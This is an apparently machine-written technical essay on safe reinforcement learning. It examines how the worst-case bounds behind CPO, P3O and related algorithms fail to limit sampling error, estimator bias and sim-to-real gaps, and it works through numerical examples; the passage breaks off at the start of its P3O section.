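# Worst-case bounds and finite-sample tests of safety constraints in reinforcement learning

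## Safety constraints and the four errors in checking them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or time spent in a forbidden area, under a limit. The usual applications are robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) adds the fine-tuning of language models, where developers want more helpful answers without more harmful ones.

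The limit is hard to check because it usually applies to the average harm over every run the agent might ever make. Engineers see only a finite number of runs, often produced by an earlier version of the agent, so a measured average below the limit is only evidence about the true average.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance, and reckless driving may be most profitable if trips pay well enough. In the constrained version, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine during training until the car meets that rate.

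### Policies, costs and limits

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ (for the car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it). The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as braking, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. One run of a policy from a starting state is a trajectory, or episode.

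A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a cost $c_t$ to every step, separate from the reward, and limits the expected total to $d$:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, and the expectation is over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment's random responses. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just under 1, makes later costs count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps from now counts 0.37 times as much as one now. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the inequality. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit.

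The value of a state is the cost still to come, on average, when the policy starts from there:

$$V_C^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Let $Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the same average when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The cost advantage is $A_C^{\pi}(s,a) = Q_C^{\pi}(s,a) - V_C^{\pi}(s)$. An action with a positive cost advantage is more dangerous than the policy's average behavior in that state.

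Many algorithms improve a policy in small steps, and they need a measure of how far the new policy $\pi'$ has moved from the old one. The usual choice is the KL divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree in state $s$. A trust region caps its average, over the states that the old policy visits, at a small number $\delta$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built their CMDP algorithm, CPO, around such a cap. A cap of 0.01 is fairly tight. If a car brakes with probability 0.50 in every state and otherwise coasts, one update can raise that probability to about 0.57 across the board.

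### A running example

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports settings for its algorithm, P3O, that give typical values for these symbols. In the AntCircle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrower safe region. In PointGoal, a simple robot heads for a target through a field of hazards.

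| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Episodes per policy update, $N$ | 30 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 |
| Cost per step | 0 or 1 |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | 0.99 |
| Trust region, $\delta$ | 0.01 |
| Cost limit, $d$ | 50 (AntCircle) or 25 (PointGoal) |
| Length of training | 10 million steps, about 333 updates |

A limit of 25 is stricter without discounting than with it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible $J_C$ is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, and the second half of an episode can contribute at most 0.65 to this total. Without discounting, the largest possible episode cost is 1,000. A robot that spends 2.5% of its steps among the hazards, spread evenly over the episode, has an undiscounted cost of 25 and a discounted cost of 2.5.

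The theory behind CPO and P3O concerns the discounted total cost, but most of the experiments don't measure it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety Gym, evaluates the undiscounted sum over an episode. Zhang and colleagues built on that paper's code and also plot cost per episode against the limit. A theorem about $J_C$ therefore does not automatically apply to the plotted numbers.

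### Three kinds of constraint

A limit on expected cost is the most common constraint, but it doesn't restrict how cost is distributed across episodes. Suppose policy A spends exactly 25 steps of every episode among the hazards. Policy B avoids the hazards in 39 of every 40 episodes, on average, and spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining one among them. Both have an expected undiscounted cost of 25. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to expected-cost limits because they treat rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose a measure based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps.

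A designer who cares about the difference can limit a probability instead:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_t c_t \ge C\Big) \le \varepsilon.$$

Which policy fails less often depends on the threshold $C$. With $C = 100$, policy A never fails and policy B fails in 2.5% of episodes. With $C = 1$, any unsafe step counts as failure, so policy A fails in every episode and policy B still fails in 2.5%.

The two kinds of limit are loosely related. The probability that an episode contains an unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. An expected-cost limit of 25 therefore only guarantees a failure probability of at most 25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a probability below 5% using this bound, the designer has to keep the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.05 per episode, a limit 500 times stricter.

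Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used that approach to train a humanoid robot and a drone. They found that training directly on the probability tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse, so they switched to an expected-cost constraint strict enough to imply the probability limit, up to a small correction for discounting. This stricter constraint can rule out policies that the probability limit allows.

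Both kinds of limit apply to a whole episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups them together as cumulative constraints and sets them apart from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every single step. In its strict form an instantaneous constraint reads

$$\mathbb{P}\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $\xi$ is the most that any one step may cost. A car's speed limit is a natural case. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints demanding certainty usually bring more safety and less reward.

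Sampling alone cannot establish a claim this strong. A policy that fails once in a million episodes will almost always complete 30 test episodes without failing, and even 30,000. Supporting the claim requires knowledge of the dynamics, used for instance in a safety filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out.

### Where a reported cost goes wrong

When a CMDP has few states and known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy without estimating anything. In AntCircle, the robot's state is a list of 113 numbers, and the algorithm isn't given the transition probabilities, so it has to rely on samples.

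Training adds another difficulty, since the algorithm must judge a new policy's cost before anyone has run that policy. Achiam and colleagues point out that an exact check would require off-policy evaluation, which means estimating one policy's cost from another policy's trajectories, and that this is known to be hard. They use a surrogate instead:

$$L(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

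The symbol $d^{\pi}$ (unrelated to the limit $d$) is the distribution of states that the old policy visits, with early states weighted more. The surrogate combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's states.

Now let $\hat{C}$ be the cost that a training run reports for $\pi'$, computed from $N$ trajectories of the old policy. Let $\bar{L}$ be the average that the same procedure would give over endless repetitions. Write $J_C^{\text{test}}$ for the new policy's true cost in the test environment and $J_C^{\text{dep}}$ for its true cost in deployment. Then

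$$J_C^{\text{dep}}(\pi') - \hat{C} = \underbrace{J_C^{\text{test}}(\pi') - L(\pi')}_{\text{policy-change error}} + \underbrace{L(\pi') - \bar{L}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\bar{L} - \hat{C}}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{J_C^{\text{dep}}(\pi') - J_C^{\text{test}}(\pi')}_{\text{deployment difference}}.$$

The equation is exact, because the intermediate terms cancel. A positive total means that the deployed policy costs more than its developers believe.

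**Policy-change error.** Suppose the old policy always slowed down before a crossing and the new one does not. Under the new policy, the car will meet pedestrians at a speed that appears nowhere in the old data, and collecting more trajectories from the old policy would not fill the gap. The well-known worst-case bounds for CPO and P3O limit only this error. Zhang and colleagues' theorem compares two exact expectations and does not depend on the number of trajectories, although they present it as an analysis of the error "when evaluated on sample trajectories". The policy-change error shrinks when the new policy stays close to the old one, and it disappears once somebody runs the new policy and measures its cost directly.

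**Bias.** The definition of $J_C$ has an infinite sum, but the data stop after 1,000 steps and so leave out any later costs. Most algorithms also estimate advantages with a critic, a neural network that predicts future cost from a state. If the critic's predictions are too low in some region, averaging them over more trajectories reduces the noise but not the bias. Extra data can also improve the critic itself, so part of this error may shrink, but it is not guaranteed to reach zero.

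**Sampling error** is ordinary statistical noise, and it can be large. Policy B has a true undiscounted cost of 25. If an engineer measures it directly on 30 fresh episodes, there is a $(39/40)^{30}$, or about 47%, chance that all 30 are clean and the engineer reports a cost of zero. Otherwise, the reported cost is at least 33, since each bad episode adds $1000/30$ to the average. Running more episodes shrinks this error toward zero, but slowly, since halving its typical size takes four times as many episodes.

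**Deployment difference.** A simulator may have the wrong friction, cleaner sensors or faster motors than the real machine, and running more simulated episodes only gives a more precise estimate of the cost in the simulator. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at the start of every episode so that an agent can't memorize one layout. Mestres and colleagues varied friction, disturbances and sensor errors during training before moving their policies onto real robots. These measures can reduce the difference, but they don't show how much remains.

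Sampling error is the only one of the four errors that more trajectories are sure to remove. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure for their algorithm. With high probability, the constraint violation stays below the estimator's bias plus a term that vanishes as the number of trajectories grows. They acknowledge that their experiments used fewer trajectories than the theorem requires, that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety the robots achieved, and that no tight figures for the bias exist.

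### What a guarantee can be about

Authors use "guarantee" for different kinds of claims. CPO's worst-case bound limits how far the policy's expected cost can exceed $d$ after a single update, provided that the algorithm solves the update problem exactly and with exact expectations. The working algorithm meets neither condition because it linearizes the problem and estimates its terms from samples.

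A guarantee about the whole learning process has to cover every policy along the way. Mestres and colleagues prove such a guarantee, in which the chance of failure adds up over the updates. For 95% confidence across the 333 updates of the running example, each update may fail with a probability of at most 0.00015. Wachi and colleagues record whether theory guarantees each algorithm's safety during training or after convergence, and they list neither guarantee for CPO or P3O. This seems to conflict with CPO's own paper, which claims near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration. The difference seems to depend on whether one assesses the idealized update or the algorithm that people actually run.

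The benchmark results support the more skeptical reading. Ray and colleagues measured how far each algorithm's final cost exceeded the limit across 18 environments, on a scale where an unconstrained algorithm scores 1. CPO scored 0.59, while a simpler method that adjusts a penalty during training, with no comparable bound on each update, scored 0.03.

The remaining question is whether one finished policy, with its parameters frozen, has an expected cost below the limit. Averages over training runs do not answer it. Zhang and colleagues report a cost of 46.18 ± 7.49 for P3O on AntCircle, where the limit is 50. The interval extends above the limit, and because the experiments used five random seeds, the figure describes what the algorithm tends to produce rather than the cost of any single policy.

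Testing the frozen policy on fresh episodes removes the policy-change error. It also makes critics unnecessary when the constraint concerns the cost of a complete episode. Sampling error and the deployment difference remain. *CORE-RL* (2026) addresses both for reward. It treats the finished policy as a black box, adds sensor noise, actuator noise, control delays of up to five time steps and layout changes, and computes a high-confidence lower bound on the reward under each combination of noise levels.

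## How far expected cost can move in one policy update

Achiam and colleagues bound CPO's policy-change error, the gap between a new policy's true cost and its surrogate cost $L(\pi')$. They start from an exact formula for the difference between two policies' costs, then replace the terms that can't be computed with upper bounds that are easier to control.

### The derivation

Let the new policy $\pi'$ run for one trajectory, and score each step with the old policy's value function. The score $c_t+\gamma V_C^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V_C^{\pi}(s_t)$ compares what happened at that step with what the old policy would have led one to expect. Its average, given the state and the action, is the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$. Now add up the discounted scores:

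$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[c_t+\gamma V_C^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V_C^{\pi}(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t-V_C^{\pi}(s_0).$$

Each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first survives. Averaged over trajectories of the new policy, the right-hand side is $J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)$. This gives the performance difference identity, which Achiam and colleagues take from a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford:

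$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because $d^{\pi'}$ is a probability distribution, with weights that sum to 1, while the discounts $\gamma^t$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The identity is exact but needs $d^{\pi'}$, the distribution of states that the new policy visits. The surrogate puts $d^{\pi}$ in its place. Write $g(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)]$ for the extra cost of taking one action from the new policy in state $s$ and following the old policy afterwards. The error of the surrogate is then

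$$J_C(\pi')-L(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\big)\,g(s).$$

Let $\varepsilon_C=\max_s|g(s)|$ be the largest such extra cost or saving in any state. The error is at most $\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the total change in the state distribution, $\sum_s|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)|$.

That total change depends on how differently the two policies act. The measure here is the total variation distance,

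$$D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)|,$$

which is 0.07 if the probability of braking rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Imagine two copies of the agent that start together, one following each policy. In state $s$ they can pick the same action except with probability $D_{TV}$. Once they disagree, they may stay in different states for the rest of the run, whose discounted weight is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Achiam and colleagues turn this into a lemma with matrix algebra:

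$$\sum_s|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

The average on the right runs over the old policy's states, for which data exist. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest difference over all states, which is harder to control. Putting the pieces together,

$$|J_C(\pi')-L(\pi')|\le\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

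One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from summing the extra costs over the whole run, and the other comes from how long the two copies can be in different states.

CPO's trust region caps the KL divergence, so one more conversion is necessary. Pinsker's inequality states that $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$ for any two distributions. Jensen's inequality lets the average move inside the square root, and the average total variation is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ for every policy in the trust region. The idealized CPO update picks the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those with $L(\pi')\le d$ and an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$. Substituting both conditions gives Proposition 2 of the CPO paper:

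$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\pi_{k+1}$ is the policy after update $k+1$. The designer chooses $d$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$, but not $\varepsilon_C$. The value of $\varepsilon_C$ cannot be computed from a batch of trajectories, because it is a maximum over every state, including states that no trajectory has visited.

In AntCircle, one batch contains 30,000 states from a continuous space with 113 dimensions. If the old policy reaches some dangerous state once in a million steps, the batch has about a 3% chance of containing it. The trust region only limits the average difference between the two policies over visited states, so they can still differ completely in a rare one. The largest estimate of $|g(s)|$ in the batch is a poor substitute for the true maximum, because it misses the unvisited states and, as the largest of 30,000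 noisy estimates, is likely to be an outlier. *Align and Filter* (2026), which restates the bound for rewards, calls the corresponding maximum "challenging to evaluate". With costs between 0 and 1, the only safe value without further knowledge is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible advantage.

### A case small enough to check

Consider a machine with two states, working and failed. It starts out working. At each step the policy either continues safely or takes an action that breaks the machine for good, after which every step costs 1. The old policy takes the breaking action with probability 0.01, the new one with probability 0.02. The agent's actions have no effect in the failed state, so we can assume the two policies agree there.

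For a breaking probability $p$, the expected cost solves $V=\gamma[(1-p)V+p/(1-\gamma)]$. With $\gamma=0.9$ this gives 0.826 for the old policy and 1.525 for the new one. In the working state, the new policy's extra cost is $g=0.9\times0.01\times(10-0.826)=0.0826$. In the failed state it is zero, so $\varepsilon_C=0.0826$. The old policy's discounted share of time in the working state is 0.917, and the surrogate comes to

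$$0.826+10\times0.917\times0.0826=1.583.$$

The surrogate overestimates the expected cost by 0.058 because it ignores the change in how much time the policy spends in each state. The new policy breaks the machine sooner, so it spends less time (a share of 0.847) in the only state where it can do harm. This error is on the safe side, but the surrogate underestimates the cost when a new policy spends more time in the states where it acts dangerously.

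The table compares this error with what the bounds allow, and repeats the calculation with $\gamma=0.99$ and everything else unchanged.

| | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| True cost, old policy | 0.826 | 49.7 |
| True cost, new policy | 1.525 | 66.4 |
| Surrogate for the new policy | 1.583 | 74.7 |
| Actual error of the surrogate | 0.058 | 8.3 |
| Error allowed by the total-variation bound | 0.136 | 49.5 |
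| Error allowed by the KL bound | 0.63 | 309 |
| Largest possible cost, $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 | 100 |

At $\gamma=0.9$ the bounds are loose but usable. Even the KL version keeps the new cost below 2.3 out of a possible 10. At $\gamma=0.99$ the KL version allows an error three times the largest cost the machine could incur, so it is vacuous, meaning true but weaker than what is already known. The update is modest, with an average KL divergence of about 0.002, well inside the usual trust region of 0.01.

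Most of the slack at $\gamma=0.9$ comes from Pinsker's inequality. Multiplying by the maximum $\varepsilon_C$ in both states, although the extra cost in the failed state is zero, doubles the error from 0.058 to 0.116. The lemma about state distributions raises it to 0.136. Using Pinsker's inequality to convert total variation to KL then multiplies it by 4.6. The inequality is almost exact when the probabilities are near one half. For the car that brakes with probability 0.57 instead of 0.50, it gives 0.070, which matches the true total variation to three decimals. It is much looser for rare actions, which are often the ones that matter for safety. For a change from 0.01 to 0.02, it gives 0.044, while the true total variation is 0.010.

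Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight only in the sense that the bound and the true difference are both zero when the two policies are identical. They also show that their theorem holds for any function in place of the old value function $V_C^{\pi}$, and that using the new policy's own value function removes the error term, making the bound exact even when the policies differ. They note that finding that function for every candidate policy would take too much computation. Having it would also make the surrogate unnecessary.

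### The bound at ordinary settings

For the running example, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the excess that Proposition 2 permits above the limit is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99}{0.01^2}\,\varepsilon_C\approx1{,}400\,\varepsilon_C.$$

The discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous once $\varepsilon_C$ passes 0.071, or a smaller value if the limit $d$ is above zero. Even a small change in the policy can push $\varepsilon_C$ past that point. Suppose a trip through a hazard costs 10, and in a single state the new policy makes such a trip one percentage point more likely, other things being equal. Then $\varepsilon_C$ is at least 0.1 and the permitted excess is at least 140.

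CPO's experiments used $\gamma=0.995$, which raises the multiplier to about 5,600. In the Point-Gather task, a simple robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. Each of the eight bombs costs 1, so the total cost never exceeds 8, and the limit is 0.1. With an $\varepsilon_C$ of only 0.0015, the bound already allows the cost to exceed the limit by more than 8.

A smaller trust region would tighten the bound but limit how much the policy can change in each update. With $\varepsilon_C=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, holding the permitted excess to 5 requires a $\delta$ of about 0.000013, roughly 800 times smaller than the usual value. The car could then raise its probability of braking from 0.50 to only about 0.5025 in one update. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because $\varepsilon_C$ depends on the new policy and tends to shrink along with the step.

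*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about TRPO, the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO builds on. A trust region sized by the theory has a total-variation radius of $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this radius is 0.0013, compared with 0.07 for the braking example under the usual cap. At $\gamma=1$ the region contains only the old policy, so learning stops.

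### What the bound assumes about the data

The number of trajectories appears nowhere in Proposition 2. The proof treats $J_C(\pi_k)$, the average advantage and the average KL divergence as exact expectations, whereas a real algorithm can only check its constraint on an estimate $\hat L(\pi')$. If the algorithm ensures that $\hat L(\pi')\le d$, what follows from the theory is

$$J_C(\pi')\le d+\big[L(\pi')-\hat L(\pi')\big]+\frac{\sqrt{2\bar\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

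where $\bar\delta$ is the true average KL divergence of the update, which may differ from its value on the batch. The bracket holds the bias and the sampling error together, and CPO's theorem places no limit on it.

Policy B from the earlier comparison, which spends one episode in 40 entirely among the hazards, shows how large the bracket can be. Its true discounted cost is 2.5, but 47% of batches contain no such episode and give an estimate of zero. With a limit of 1, the algorithm would then treat the policy as 1 below the limit when it is actually 1.5 above. Shrinking the trust region, even to zero, does not correct this error.

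### The algorithm that people run

The idealized update is too expensive for a neural network with thousands of parameters $\theta$, so CPO solves a simplified version. It estimates four quantities from the batch: the gradient $g_r$ of the surrogate reward, the gradient $b$ of the surrogate cost, the matrix $H$ that describes how fast the KL divergence grows, and the current violation $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$. It then solves

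$$\max_\theta\; g_r^T(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^T(\theta-\theta_k)\le0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^TH(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

The reward and the cost are now linear in the parameters, and the trust region is an ellipsoid. With a single constraint, this problem has a closed-form solution. Inverting $H$ would be too slow, so CPO approximates the products of $H^{-1}$ with the gradients using the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver.

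Since a linear approximation can be wrong over a whole step, CPO then runs a backtracking line search. The search tries the full step and shortens it until the estimated surrogate cost and the estimated KL divergence meet their limits. This catches linearization errors on the batch, but it can't reveal that the batch is unrepresentative, because the search uses the same trajectories that produced the step.

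Sometimes no step within the trust region can bring even the linearized cost below the limit. That happens when $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\delta\,b^TH^{-1}b}$, the largest reduction available. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step,

$$\theta=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^TH^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which lowers the estimated cost as fast as the trust region permits. Proposition 2 doesn't cover such an update, since its proof requires the surrogate cost to be within the limit.

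Finally, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin by replacing the cost $C$ with $C^+=C+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small neural network, retrained at every iteration, makes the prediction. This cost shaping also raises the cost before the agent reaches the boundary, where the original cost jumps from 0 to 1. Because $\Delta$ is never negative, keeping the expected total of $C^+$ under the limit keeps the expected total of $C$ under it too. But the margin depends on the network's predictions, so it is zero in regions where the network wrongly predicts no danger, and its size is unrelated to the excess in Proposition 2.

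CPO's safety can depend heavily on implementation choices that the theorem doesn't cover. For example, CPO estimates advantages by blending observed costs with a critic's predictions, in proportions set by a parameter. For the more complex robots, relying fully on observed costs led to large overestimates of the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues fixed this by searching over three values of the parameter.

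### CPO's experiments

The experiments used two tasks, Circle (the same kind of task as AntCircle) and Gather (the one with apples and bombs). A point mass and a four-legged "ant" did both, and a simple humanoid did only Circle. The main comparison was with primal-dual optimization, which adjusts a penalty during training. Each curve is an average of 5 runs for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

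CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task and kept it there. The primal-dual method usually met the limit eventually but overshot on the way. In Ant-Circle, its cost spiked at around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the penalty couldn't rise fast enough. Fixed penalties did worse in the same task, where a penalty coefficient of 1 led to policies with very high costs and a coefficient of 5 led to policies that never earned any reward.

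CPO followed the limit almost exactly in the two point-mass tasks, which are the simplest and have the most episodes per update. If the reported batch sizes count time steps, as is customary, Point-Gather had more than 3,000 episodes per update and Point-Circle at least 750, compared with 200 for the ant and 50 for the humanoid. Smaller sampling error may therefore explain some of the accuracy.

In every task except Point-Gather, the curves show the shaped cost $C^+$ rather than the true cost, because the algorithm constrained $C^+$. A separate ablation measured the true cost and found that CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without shaping, and that adding shaping almost eliminated the remaining violations. Achiam and colleagues conclude that shaping almost completely compensates for CPO's approximation errors, but this is a finding about these tasks and doesn't follow from the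 theory.

Proposition 2 can't explain these results, since almost any curve would satisfy a bound with a multiplier of 5,600. Feedback is a more likely explanation, because CPO measures the cost again at every iteration and the next update has to compensate if the last one went too far. But CPO had the same feedback in the Safety Gym benchmark, where its violations were far larger, so feedback doesn't reliably prevent large violations.

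### Later versions of the bound

Several later papers adapt the bound to other constraints. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an artificial cost during training to offset cost estimates that are too low. This lowers the bound by the expected total of the added cost, but the $\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$ term doesn't change.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, drop discounting and constrain the long-run average cost per step. Their motive is that a discounted constraint can favor policies that are safe in the short term only. CPO's bound is no use for this purpose: as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the error it allows grows without limit, even after rescaling to a cost per step. They replace one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a constant $\sigma^*$ that measures how slowly the system forgets its starting state. If $\bar L$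 is the surrogate for the average cost $\bar J_C$, their bound reads

$$|\bar J_C(\pi')-\bar L(\pi')|\le2\,\sigma^*\,\bar\varepsilon_C\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

Here $\bar\varepsilon_C$ is the undiscounted counterpart of $\varepsilon_C$, and $d_\pi$ is the long-run share of time the old policy spends in each state. The constant is the largest value of $(1-\lambda)^{-1/2}$ over all policies, where $\lambda \neq 1$ is an eigenvalue of the policy's transition matrix. When $\lambda$ is near 1, the starting state can affect the distribution over states for many steps.

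The lemma behind $\sigma^*$ seems to be wrong as stated. For example, suppose one action breaks a working machine with certainty and another breaks it with probability 0.001, and a broken machine returns to work with probability 0.01 per step. If a policy change doubles the chance of breaking from 0.01 to 0.02 per step, the share of time that the machine is broken rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a total variation of 0.167. The lemma allows a change of only 0.048, with $\sigma^*$ equal to 9.5. For two states, the exact factor is $1/(1-\lambda)$ under the new policy, without the square root. The older, larger constant that Agnihotri and colleagues tried to improve does hold here. Any such constant depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know, so the average-cost bound contains two quantities that samples don't provide.

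ACPO did better in experiments than this suggests, earning 52.5% more average reward than CPO in Point-Gather and 41.1% more in Ant-Gather, without more violations. But it violated the constraints more often in the two traffic-like tasks with larger state spaces. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) adds e-COP, an algorithm for episodes of fixed length.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) constrains the highest cost at any single step of an episode. CPO's bound applies to a sum of costs, so the paper writes this maximum as a sum. It tracks the highest cost so far, starting from zero, and adds up the increases. If the costs are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the increases are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which sum to the maximum of 5. The expected total of these increases, $J_D$, obeys a bound like CPO's, with the episode length $H$ in the role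 of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Their algorithm, SCPO, also uses the bound differently. CPO lets the cost exceed the limit by the size of the error term. SCPO subtracts a margin in advance, by requiring

$$J_D(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}\big[A_D^{\pi_k}\big]+2(H+1)\,\varepsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}\le w,$$

where $w$ is the most that the worst step may cost on average and $\varepsilon_D$ is the counterpart of $\varepsilon_C$. On paper, the new policy then meets the limit exactly, with no permitted excess. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only in expectation, so individual episodes can still break the limit.

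The experiments don't really test that guarantee. They set the cost limit to zero, and because the left side of the tightened constraint includes a positive margin, no policy with nonnegative costs can start out satisfying it. The line search then only requires that an update not raise the estimated cost. SCPO reached nearly zero cost in most tasks under this rule rather than under the guarantee.

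The paper also compares the bound with the true value during training, which few papers do. For a simple robot among eight hazards, the true value lay between 0.01 and 0.05, and the estimated bound was about 0.001 above it. This gap is much smaller than the calculations for CPO would suggest. Early in training, however, the two curves overlapped. The plotted curve was only an estimate of the bound, and the paper attributes the overlap to approximation error.

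In a sequel, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO), Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) aim for a high probability of safety by bounding the variance of the worst step's cost as well as its mean. The bound contains several maxima over states. Estimates of one maximum were so erratic that they replaced it with a number chosen by hand, and they replaced others with averages because training was more stable that way. They also tuned a factor that the theory fixes at 1. The method worked well in their tests, but the theorem doesn't cover it with these changes.

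Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend the bound to limits on the probability of a high total cost. Their bound on expected cost has the same multiplier as Proposition 2, and they note that it loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. They also state that their bounds, like CPO's, "omit accounting for any error" in estimating advantages and costs from trajectories.

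### Is the bound meant as a number?

Defenders of CPO can reply that this arithmetic misses the theorem's purpose, which is to explain why the update has the form it has. The bound shows that the surrogate is a reasonable approximation to the true cost near the old policy, that limiting the average KL divergence is enough to control the error, and that the error vanishes as the step shrinks.

Much in the CPO paper supports this reading. Achiam and colleagues write that the bound "justifies" using the surrogate. They also derive an update that would satisfy the constraint every time, by adding the full error term to the estimated cost, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small. Their experiments used the same trust-region size, $\delta = 0.01$, for a limit of 0.1 and a limit of 10. If they had calculated that size from Proposition 2, it would have varied with the limit, the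 discount factor and $\varepsilon_C$.

This is a convincing defence of the algorithm's design. But the paper's abstract also contains a claim of "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", and other researchers have accepted it. Tangri and Calliess write that CPO uses trust-region theory "to guarantee worst-case limits on training-time violations", even though they explain in the same paper what the bound omits. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily take "near" to mean within a few percent, but at CPO's own settings the permitted excess is 5,600 times a quantity that nobody has measured.

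The design argument is a reason to take small steps, but it doesn't establish how small they must be. The evidence that 0.01 is small enough comes from experiments. For a particular policy, better evidence is available soon after the update, because CPO collects its next batch by running the new policy. The average cost in that batch directly estimates $J_C(\pi_{k+1})$, with sampling error but no policy-change error.

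## The worst-case error of P3O's penalized objective

P3O is designed to find the same constrained update as CPO without linearizing the problem or computing with large matrices. Zhang and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty and minimize the penalized objective by ordinary gradient descent. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, this objective has the same best policy as the constrained problem, and they bound the error from evaluating a new policy on states visited by the old one.

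### From a constraint to a penalty

Suppose there are $m$ costs, each with its own limit $d_i$. For the current policy $\pi_k$ and a candidate $\pi$, let

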